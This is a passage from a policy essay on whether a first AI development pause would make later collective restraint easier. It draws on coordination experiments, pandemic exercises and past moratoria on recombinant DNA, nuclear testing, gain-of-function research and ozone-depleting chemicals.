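Starting small is also less effective when people can gain by cheating. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, and varied how a fixed total stake was split between the two rounds. Starting with smaller stakes and raising them in the second round worked best, but cooperation in the second round was still low.

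### Letting in new members

A slowdown could instead start with a few countries and expand, which might help because small groups coordinate much more easily. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collected results from weak-link experiments. By the fifth round, both players were choosing 7, the highest number, in 86% of the 37 pairs, while at least one player was choosing 1, the lowest, in all 14 groups of eight or more.

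Weber grew groups from pairs, usually by adding one person at a time until there were 12. In nine groups the newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had seen it. Three of these groups reached 12 members with everybody still choosing 7, and two others kept the lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds. In the other four, the lowest choice fell to 1. It also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12 members and in all three groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the history. With so few groups, the statistical evidence is fairly weak (one-tailed p-values of 0.1 and 0.07 when each group counts as one observation), but the results suggest that a good record helps only if newcomers know about it.

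In a related experiment, Weber let four "managers" decide when to add members to their groups. All four added people too quickly, and effort fell. Two started again, added people more slowly, and kept effort at 6 or 7 in groups of 12.

Group members can also learn to expect decline. In one of Weber's groups, the lowest choice fell by one whenever somebody joined, and several members eventually lowered their choices in advance. Governments might similarly learn to prepare for the next collapse if each pause in a series ended a little worse than the last.

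Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let groups merge and members leave. Large, well-coordinated groups came to dominate most of their experimental communities, and people who had doubts at first eventually went along. This looks promising for a club of countries that starts small. But future members in Weber's experiment only waited and collected a fixed fee until their turn came, whereas countries outside a pausing club can keep building the technology and may gain a lead that makes them less willing to join.

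### Principles and habits

The results so far mostly concern expectations about particular people or a familiar-looking choice. Two other experiments suggest that people can also learn something more general.

Cooper and Van Huyck's *Coordination and Transfer* (2017) tested whether people could learn a principle in one game and apply it in another. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in which the payoffs and the position of the cooperative choice kept changing, so nobody could succeed by repeating the same move. They then played 14 games in which each player picked one of seven numbers and tried to match a particular rank in the group's choices, such as the lowest or the middle one. People who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who hadn't, and higher numbers were better for everyone. This suggests that cooperation can carry over between games that don't look alike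 if people get enough varied practice, although international treaties offer far less practice than 75 rounds.

The experiment began as a $5 bet on whether cooperation would carry over to a new game, and the optimist lost. In the deciding session, two groups of eight learned to cooperate in stag hunts but then failed to cooperate in a weak-link game. The final version was deliberately made easier. When the target rank kept changing, players relied too much on their experience from rounds with a different target and earned less than groups whose target stayed the same.

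In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether cooperation becomes a habit. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In one version, each game was likely to continue for several rounds, which made cooperation worthwhile. In the other, most games ended after one round and cheating earned more. Everyone then played one-off games, including one where they could give part of a sum of money to a person who had no say. People who had played the longer games gave away 22.7% of the money on average, compared with 9.5% for those who had played the shorter ones.

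An expectation that the other person would cooperate can't explain the gap, since that person did nothing. In an online version with 237 Americans, the recipients hadn't even taken part in the earlier games, and the gap was still 27.4% to 16.5%. Another experiment with 122 people found that those from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish somebody who had been selfish towards a third person. This willingness seems more relevant to slowdowns than generosity is, because countries have to be willing to give something up to enforce an agreement.

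The experiment compared two kinds of training, though, so part of the gap may come from the selfish environment making people meaner. The effect was also concentrated among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, which Peysakhovich and Rand take as a sign of relying on intuition. Among the 31 people who answered all three correctly, the effect wasn't statistically significant. A government that spends months analysing a treaty is presumably more like those 31 people, so I expect habit to influence it less.

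### Recovering from a failure

Groups that stay in the same game after a failure usually keep failing, as they did in Beijing, but a fresh start or better payoffs can help. In Camerer and Knez's comparison group, only 10% of players chose 7 at the end of the first prisoner's dilemma, but 30% did at the start of the second. Camerer and Knez suspect that an expensive failure sometimes makes people want to do the opposite next time.

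In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups fall into low effort and then raised the rewards for coordinating. Effort improved, and a small increase in the rewards worked as well as a large one. According to Cooper and Van Huyck's account, effort didn't collapse again when the rewards went back down. After a failed pause, then, governments might do better to make compliance temporarily more attractive, perhaps by helping with the costs of pausing, than to repeat the same offer.

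### From students to states

The sums in these experiments were small. The Beijing players earned about $3 each, enough for a day or two of meals on campus, and Duffy and Fehr's students averaged $17. A state that gives up a lead in AI risks far more, and its leaders answer to voters, companies and generals. Leaders also leave office, so a second pause may involve the same countries but different people.

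On the other hand, most of these players couldn't talk to each other, sign anything or inspect anyone. States can do all three, which should make cooperation easier but might also make practice less necessary. The experiments also mostly test whether people's expectations and habits carry over. None tests whether laws, inspectors or verification methods carry over from one slowdown to the next, and these are some of the main things Grace hopes a first pause would leave behind.

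Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner and harder to interpret. James Rauch and Joel Watson reported in 2003 that starting small plays a role in business relationships in developing countries. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described how governments reached the 1997 OECD convention against bribing foreign officials step by step, after attempts at an immediate treaty had failed. But firms and governments choose when to start small, and they may do so mainly with partners they already expect to keep. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the later cooperation came from the early steps.

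## The comparison with pandemic preparedness

Pandemics provide one of the longest real-world records of governments practising for an emergency. Officials have rehearsed outbreaks for decades, and in 2020 they had to deal with a real one. Nobody randomly assigned countries to rehearse, so it is harder to tell what the rehearsals caused than in the experiments. But the record includes factors such as laws, budgets and civil servants changing jobs, which are absent from laboratory experiments with students.

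The UK government's (2026) pandemic strategy, published in March, has most of the usual parts of preparedness. The government watches for new diseases and stockpiles protective equipment, rotating some of it through hospitals to reduce waste. It is drafting an emergency law, due by March 2027, that ministers could introduce as soon as a pandemic threatens. Departments regularly rehearse their plans, and a taskforce led by the Cabinet Office takes over once an outbreak becomes a problem for the whole of government.

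People who compare a technology slowdown to pandemic preparedness could mean any of three things: exercises, in which people act out an emergency; standing capacity, such as the laboratories, stockpiles and legal powers a country keeps ready; or the experience some countries have of a real emergency. Grace's proposed pause is most like a real emergency, because companies would actually stop work, but someone who wants a slowdown for the practice could also settle for an exercise in which nobody stops anything.

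### What the exercises left behind

In October 2016 about 950 people spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, responding to an imaginary flu that would kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people in the UK. They concluded that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. An official review released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists four key lessons and 22 detailed ones. The key lessons were to write down who does what in a pandemic, prepare to relax some laws, find out how the public would react, and be able to move extra staff and supplies wherever they run short.

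The lesson about laws had the most visible result. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, and in March 2020 ministers used it as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. The UK government concedes that the draft didn't contain every power ministers needed. Officials made less progress on the lesson about roles. The Cabinet Office drew up a new central document defining roles in 2025, nine years after Cygnus, and an exercise that autumn still found that decision-making roles needed to be clearer, particularly for local bodies.

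Planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from much of the follow-up work to Exercise Cygnus. Another problem was that the exercise was about flu, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had thought much harder about coping with the sick and the dead than about stopping a virus from spreading. The students in Camerer and Knez's experiment had similar trouble continuing to cooperate once their choices had new labels.

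The US government rehearsed its response to a pandemic only a few months before Covid. *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes four days in August 2019 in which 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals dealt with an imaginary bird flu. In the scenario, 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die, as Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* reported. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The main federal disaster fund probably couldn't pay for a pandemic response, and HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately. American factories couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

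HHS finished its report in January 2020, and most of these problems then occurred during the Covid pandemic. Congress didn't approve emergency money until March, the same month the White House transferred leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA, the disaster agency. The exercise was good at finding faults, but it came too late for anyone to fix them. It may still have helped the people who took part. Government Technology reported that dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department had been involved, and that many of them were soon leading the state's Covid response.

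More time might not have helped much. *Biodefense* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 74 exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved several federal agencies. It also examined 19 reports written after exercises or real outbreaks, which contained over 500 findings, and found long-standing problems. The agencies didn't routinely work together to track the results or look for root causes. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's majority report on the early response to Covid (2022) also described decades of warnings about poor planning.

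There is little research on whether exercises improve the response to a real emergency. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence. Few of the studies had checked whether those people did better in a real emergency.

The UK has since held a larger exercise, Pegasus. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), it was the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history and involved every government department. It had three core days, spread over six weeks. A minister told the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer, with a full report in the winter. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for governments to publish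 what they learn from such exercises and to hold one at least every three years, whereas Pegasus came nine years after Cygnus.

The draft bill is probably the most encouraging of these examples for a slowdown. It cost little, stayed usable for years and saved time when it was needed. But officials had to write it after the exercise. A first pause would leave something similar behind only if somebody had the job and the money to turn its lessons into laws and procedures.

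### Whether prepared countries did better

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the average score was 40.2. The results looked embarrassing when Covid arrived a few months later.

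| Country | Index score, 2019 | Rank | Reported Covid deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 1 | about 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 2 | about 1,100 |
| Thailand | 73.2 | 6 | about 1 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 9 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 35 | about 5 |
| Vietnam | 49.1 | 50 | under 1 |

A comparison like this is unfair to well-prepared countries in at least two ways. Countries with good laboratories find and report more of their deaths, which can make them look worse. Rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations, and Covid was far more dangerous for old people.

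Researchers who tried to correct for these things disagree. A large team writing in *The Lancet* in 2022 compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for age and other factors, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Higher trust in government and in other people, however, was linked to fewer infections. If those links were causal, the team estimated, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 13%, and raising trust in other people to that level would have cut them by about 40%. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, using age-adjusted estimates that included unreported deaths.

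The second study used the better measure of deaths, so capacity does seem to have made some difference. But under any of these methods, the United States did far worse than its score would suggest. The index measured a country's capacity but could not measure whether its leaders would use it or its citizens would cooperate. A country could likewise have the inspectors and legal powers to slow a technology without its leaders using them or its citizens cooperating.

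### Countries that had been through it before

The best evidence that practice helps comes from places that had recently suffered a similar disease. In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, to South Korea. It spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, and the government made the outbreak worse by at first refusing to name the hospitals. Afterwards South Korea changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, trace contacts using phone and bank-card records, and tell the public where patients had been.

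These changes mattered within days of South Korea finding its first Covid case on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval. They approved the first test on 4 February. According to Reuters, about two dozen health officials had also happened to rehearse in December 2019, working through an imaginary case in which a Korean family caught a mysterious pneumonia on a trip to China.

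Taiwan had 346 probable cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which, like Covid, is caused by a coronavirus, in 2003. It set up a national command centre for health emergencies the next year. On 31 December 2019, the day China told the WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Jason Wang and colleagues listed at least 124 measures that Taiwan took over the following weeks. The vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had become health minister during the SARS outbreak. Taiwan recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020.

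This is about the strongest evidence for carry-over available outside a laboratory, because the laws, institutions and people involved all trace back to the earlier outbreak. But it has clear limits. Both countries could control their borders more easily than most, and many people there already wore masks when ill. New Zealand did about as well without a recent coronavirus outbreak to learn from. Canada created a national public health agency in response to SARS, which killed 44 people there, but it recorded more than 15,000 Covid deaths in 2020. China built a national system for reporting infectious diseases after SARS, but local officials in Wuhan still held back early reports.

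South Korea and Taiwan also learned fairly specific skills. Both had practised finding and isolating cases, but vaccination was a different task. When Covid finally spread in Taiwan in May 2021, hardly anyone there had been vaccinated.

The deaths from MERS and SARS were frightening, and nobody in South Korea had to argue about whether the danger was real. That must have made it easier to pass new laws. A pause that ends without a visible disaster wouldn't give lawmakers that motive, although it might still give officials useful experience.

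### When the emergency doesn't come

The United States has tried something close to an uneventful pause. In early 1976, a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of 1918, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The campaign began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the flu never spread. Meanwhile, doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people, roughly one extra case for every 100,000. The government stopped the campaign in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

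Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the next administration, thought that officials had combined too many decisions into one. The government could have made and stored the vaccine in the spring, then waited for signs of spread before injecting anyone. The common claim that the campaign caused lasting distrust of flu vaccines is hard to show, since the Vietnam War and Watergate had already damaged trust in the US government. But the campaign did leave officials reluctant to repeat it.

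A similar thing happened in France in 2009, when another swine flu turned out milder than governments had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated around six million people, and critics accused the health minister of waste. By the start of 2020, the government had let its stockpile of surgical masks fall from about a billion to 117 million, fewer than it had owned before it overprepared. Embarrassment was one cause, and another was a 2013 policy change that left employers to provide masks for their own staff.

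Research on false alarms partly supports the worry that they make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the US where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that unnecessary hurricane evacuations did little to deter people in South Carolina from planning to leave next time. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), where people decided whether to treat roads against ice, false alarms had only a modest effect, and people made better decisions when forecasts included a probability.

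The icy-road result is a problem for anyone who wants a pause without estimating the danger. If a year passes without disaster, officials who said only that the danger was serious look more mistaken than officials who gave a 10% chance of disaster, because the 10% estimate allowed for an uneventful year.

Covid was a real emergency, but it still left parts of the US less able to act. According to *The Washington Post*, at least 30 states passed laws limiting public-health authority between the start of the pandemic and 2023. Ohio's legislature, for example, overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed Americans repeatedly and found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

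During Covid, scientists also learned to design and test vaccines much faster than before, so it is hard to say whether the US is now better or worse prepared overall. The readers who argued about Covid under Grace's post couldn't settle this either. An AI pause might provoke less anger than a lockdown, since most people could keep using the systems they already have. The anger would come mainly from companies and investors, who are fewer but better organised.

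### An agreement with a missing annex

Covid also pushed governments to negotiate. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reported that the WHO's member states adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Even after a pandemic that killed millions, governments wouldn't let an international body order restraint. The agreement states that the WHO has no authority to make countries impose lockdowns, ban travellers or require vaccination.

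The agreement isn't in force because negotiators got it adopted by postponing the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Manufacturers that join the system are supposed to aim to make 20% of their production of pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO. Countries were meant to finish the annex by May 2026. In July, BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reported that a seventh round of talks had ended without a breakthrough, and that no country can start to ratify the agreement until the annex is complete. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

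African countries want the sharing of samples and the sharing of benefits to have equal weight. Cullinan (2026) reported in November, in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, that they had proposed letting countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data, and requiring companies to sign a contract with the WHO before getting access. According to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the new target is May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

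Grace would be right to cite this as evidence that international institutions take a long time to build. But it also suggests that a shared emergency can do much less to create them than people hope. Governments have had more success revising a treaty they already had, the International Health Regulations. They agreed on a major revision in 2005, two years after SARS, and on further amendments in 2024, which took effect in September 2025. If agreements to slow a technology work similarly, the first one might be most valuable as a text that governments can amend later.

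### Where the analogy holds

Everyone in a pandemic exercise knows there is no virus, but the practice can still be worthwhile. So pandemic preparedness supports the idea that practice can have value even when the thing people practise on is harmless.

However, the practice is worthwhile only because pandemics keep happening. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 1 Report* that experts expect another pandemic and that the question is when. The world had pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or about one every 20 years. At 5% a year, the chance of one starting within three years is about 14%, and within nine years about 37%. Counting past pandemics therefore gives a value for q in the earlier formula for the value of practice, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to count.

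Exercises are also cheap. The British government's response to Covid cost it at least £300 billion. Suppose an exercise would save 1% of that in the next pandemic, and the chance of a pandemic before the next exercise is 14%. The exercise would then be worth about £420 million, not counting any lives saved, which is far more than three days of officials' time costs. Daily life can also continue during an exercise, whereas a moratorium stops the activity itself and so needs a much stronger justification. The closest equivalent to Pegasus would be a few days in which companies and governments act out a pause while the real work continues, with somebody hiding a training run and inspectors trying to find it.

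A country benefits from preparing for a pandemic even if it does so alone. South Korea's tests worked whether or not its neighbours had any, and New Zealand could keep the virus out while it spread elsewhere. A country that slows its own AI companies gets much less protection if its rivals carry on. Pandemic preparedness is therefore an easier problem than a collective slowdown, and success at it is weak evidence that a slowdown would succeed.

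Nobody wants a pandemic virus. In 2020 governments competed for masks and vaccines, as HHS had predicted after the Crimson Contagion exercise. Airlines and restaurants opposed restrictions because the restrictions hurt their business, and they would have welcomed the end of the virus. With AI, companies and countries compete for the dangerous technology itself, and its makers can spend their profits on lobbying. The prisoner's dilemma is a better model of this competition than a disease is.

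In a pandemic, people can also see whether restraint works. Infections start to fall a few weeks after a successful lockdown, and hospitals have fewer patients. A pause on a technology has no comparable signal, so neither its supporters nor its critics could cite a falling number as a reason to end it.

Some parts of the analogy still hold. In both cases leaders have to act before they are sure, officials need legal powers and a clear chain of command, and people remember whether the last response seemed worth it. The pandemic record is a good guide to those parts but a poor one to whether rivals would keep an agreement.

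### Covid as a rehearsal for AI

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made a more direct comparison in 2020, when she considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful gradually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had defined this as economic output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Many people expected gradual change to be safer because society could learn from early problems, act on warnings and agree in time that the danger was serious.

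Krakovna thought that Covid had offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. They hadn't applied the lessons of SARS. Many countries failed to use February 2020 to buy protective equipment and build up testing. As late as March, writers were still describing the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that gradual progress might not be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improved.

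Her readers found several weak points. One argued that most institutions had reacted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI gave several years of warning. The same reader thought that people could prevent dangerous AI by deciding not to build it, an option nobody has with a disease. Another thought that a pandemic appears more suddenly than AI would, since everybody would notice AI doing more and more of the world's work.

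Krakovna replied that previous epidemics had given plenty of notice, and that people could see AI's economic effects without believing that something far more powerful was coming. A robot in every home might even reassure them. She also disagreed that Covid's problems were mostly new, since anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have predicted a shortage of masks. The exercise reports support her on this point, because HHS had predicted such a shortage five months earlier.

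The argument about two months seems the most important for slowdowns. It depends on whether institutions that react quickly to a crisis would also react to smaller incidents that accumulate slowly. Governments shut schools and borders in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up. They did much less in February, when they already had good warnings but the hospitals weren't full.

The events of 2026 are a little more encouraging than Krakovna's account, since nobody had to die before Anthropic paused some training or the US government put controls on new models. But these responses came from the company that had the incident and the government that regulates it. Similarly, the places that learned from SARS in 2003 were mostly the ones it hit, while countries that only watched kept preparing for flu.

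## What past moratoria left behind

Past moratoria are a closer guide than pandemic preparation to what a slowdown leaves behind, because a moratorium requires people to stop making a technology. For each one, it helps to know why people stopped, whether they had estimated the risk, how the moratorium ended, what institutions or norms remained, and whether the next act of restraint was easier.

### Recombinant DNA

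Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and the genes worked there. Some biologists worried that a later experiment might produce a gut bacterium that made toxins or caused cancer.

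In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or drug resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any data existed.

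Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set stronger containment for riskier experiments, in four levels that ran from lab coats and a ban on eating up to air locks and compulsory showers. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The scientists ranked the risks without putting a probability on any of them. Estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive" at first, so the rules would start strict and change with experience.

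The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these terms into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments it required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. NIH (2019) narrowed the guidelines to focus on biosafety. They had been in place for 50 years when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and still relies on local safety committees.

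The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the nearest real example of practising a slowdown on something harmless. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Nobody knew that in 1974, so the moratorium wasn't a drill, but it left behind a working system of oversight even though no disaster had prompted it. It also doesn't seem to have discredited its organisers, as a false alarm might have. Paul Berg, who led the effort, thought early caution had helped the technology succeed. James Watson, who had also signed the letter calling for the moratorium, soon came to regard it as a mistake.

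The next pause came much later. When flu researchers stopped some of their work in 2012, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) identified only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium. Berg and David Baltimore helped revive the idea in 2015 by joining a call to hold off on making babies with edited genes. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made two such babies.

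### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The public was frightened of radioactive fallout, and the three governments were starting talks on a permanent ban. Scientists disagreed about how many people fallout would kill, and the governments didn't tie the pause to any estimate. They had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

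The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. In October it set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out about 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

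In August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did so even though further restraint had looked harder, as one of Grace's readers feared it would after a botched pause. They negotiated the final text in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which are easy to confuse with earthquakes. The two sides had never agreed on the inspections needed to tell them apart.

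The moratorium on nuclear testing probably helped bring about the partial test ban treaty. Years of talks had shown which tests outsiders could detect from a distance, and the American government had begun spending heavily on seismology. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and that may have mattered far more than anything they had learned from the moratorium. The partial treaty also had drawbacks. Testing moved underground for decades, and the comprehensive ban that countries signed in 1996 has never entered into force.

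### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government asked two journals to leave key details out of the papers. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments discuss it. They gave no estimate of the risk, and referred to a "perceived fear" of an accidental release. The pause was also partly meant to keep governments from stopping the research, a worry Fouchier acknowledged.

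Michael Osterholm, a member of the board that advised the government on the papers, doubted that 60 days would be enough, and the pause lasted a year. Almost eight months into it, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that scientists should restart wherever their own governments had approved the safety conditions. The letter that ended the pause, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, argued that such a virus might also evolve in nature, and that the benefits of studying it therefore outweighed the risks.

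Less than two years later, in October 2014, the US government imposed its own pause. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, here meaning those likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, traced the pause to safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories.

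This time people did try to estimate the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own research would start one less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so an official would have had to decide which to trust before using either.

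The government reviewed the risks and benefits for three years and then lifted the pause. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) says that a panel will instead review any proposal that scientists could "reasonably" expect to create an especially dangerous virus, but it sets no numerical threshold for that test. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that, according to the NIH's director, the agency kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout the pause.

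In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered officials to write stricter rules within a few months. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines had passed without new rules. The rules came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline projects, where experts would expect such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", a threshold the policy does not quantify.

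Judging by what the government managed to do, restraint got easier each time. A voluntary 60-day pause led to a three-year funding pause and then to a funding ban with no end date. Officials also reused earlier work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the list of experiments in Trump's order resembled those in earlier policies, and the seven outcomes in the 2026 rules closely follow a list from 2012. Keeping the definitions may have helped, as keeping the labels did in Camerer and Knez's experiment. But each step also had a new trigger, and Covid, which some people blame on a laboratory, is an obvious reason for the latest step.

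Scientists had volunteered for a moratorium in 2012, but they later became less cooperative. In 2026 the American Society for Microbiology protested that the new policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules disliked the vague wording. Lipsitch, one of those supporters, told a reporter that the policy could be both too lax and too strict. The same article, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Losing scientists' goodwill is a practical problem because the policy relies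 on researchers to report their own risky work.

### The ozone agreements

The best example of governments reusing arrangements for collective restraint is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemicals that damage it, mainly CFCs, were common in fridges and spray cans. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to freeze and then halve their production and use of five CFCs. This was a collective slowdown, although it phased down an existing product rather than pausing research.

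Of the past moratoria, the international limits on CFCs had the best risk estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that without limits, CFCs would eventually cause millions of extra skin cancer deaths among Americans. American manufacturers had also come to support international limits, partly because they expected to sell the substitutes.

Governments kept going. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996 and added more chemicals. Several parts of the agreement made this easier:

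- Members can tighten the timetable for a chemical that is already on the list by a vote, which then binds all of them without a new treaty. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that countries ratify.
- Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the ozone layer and the available substitutes.
- A fund pays the extra costs of poorer countries.
- Members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement. The more countries joined, the more an outsider lost, which helped to turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt.

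In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, governments used the same institutions to address a different danger. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. Even with 30 years of institutions behind them, they took seven years to get from the first proposals to an agreement. Still, they could use the existing fund, panels and habit of meeting, which is what Grace hopes for from a first pause.

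It is unclear how well the Montreal Protocol's institutions would work for other industries. The Kigali Amendment involved the same industry and often the same companies. Governments also copied the basic design of the ozone agreements, a general convention followed by a protocol with targets, for their climate agreements of 1992 and 1997, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute in the 1990s, and the countries that depended on them had much more to lose.

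Compliance was also unusually easy to check, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists can measure them there. Inspectors couldn't find a secret laboratory or data centre that way. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had gone up. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

### Mirror life

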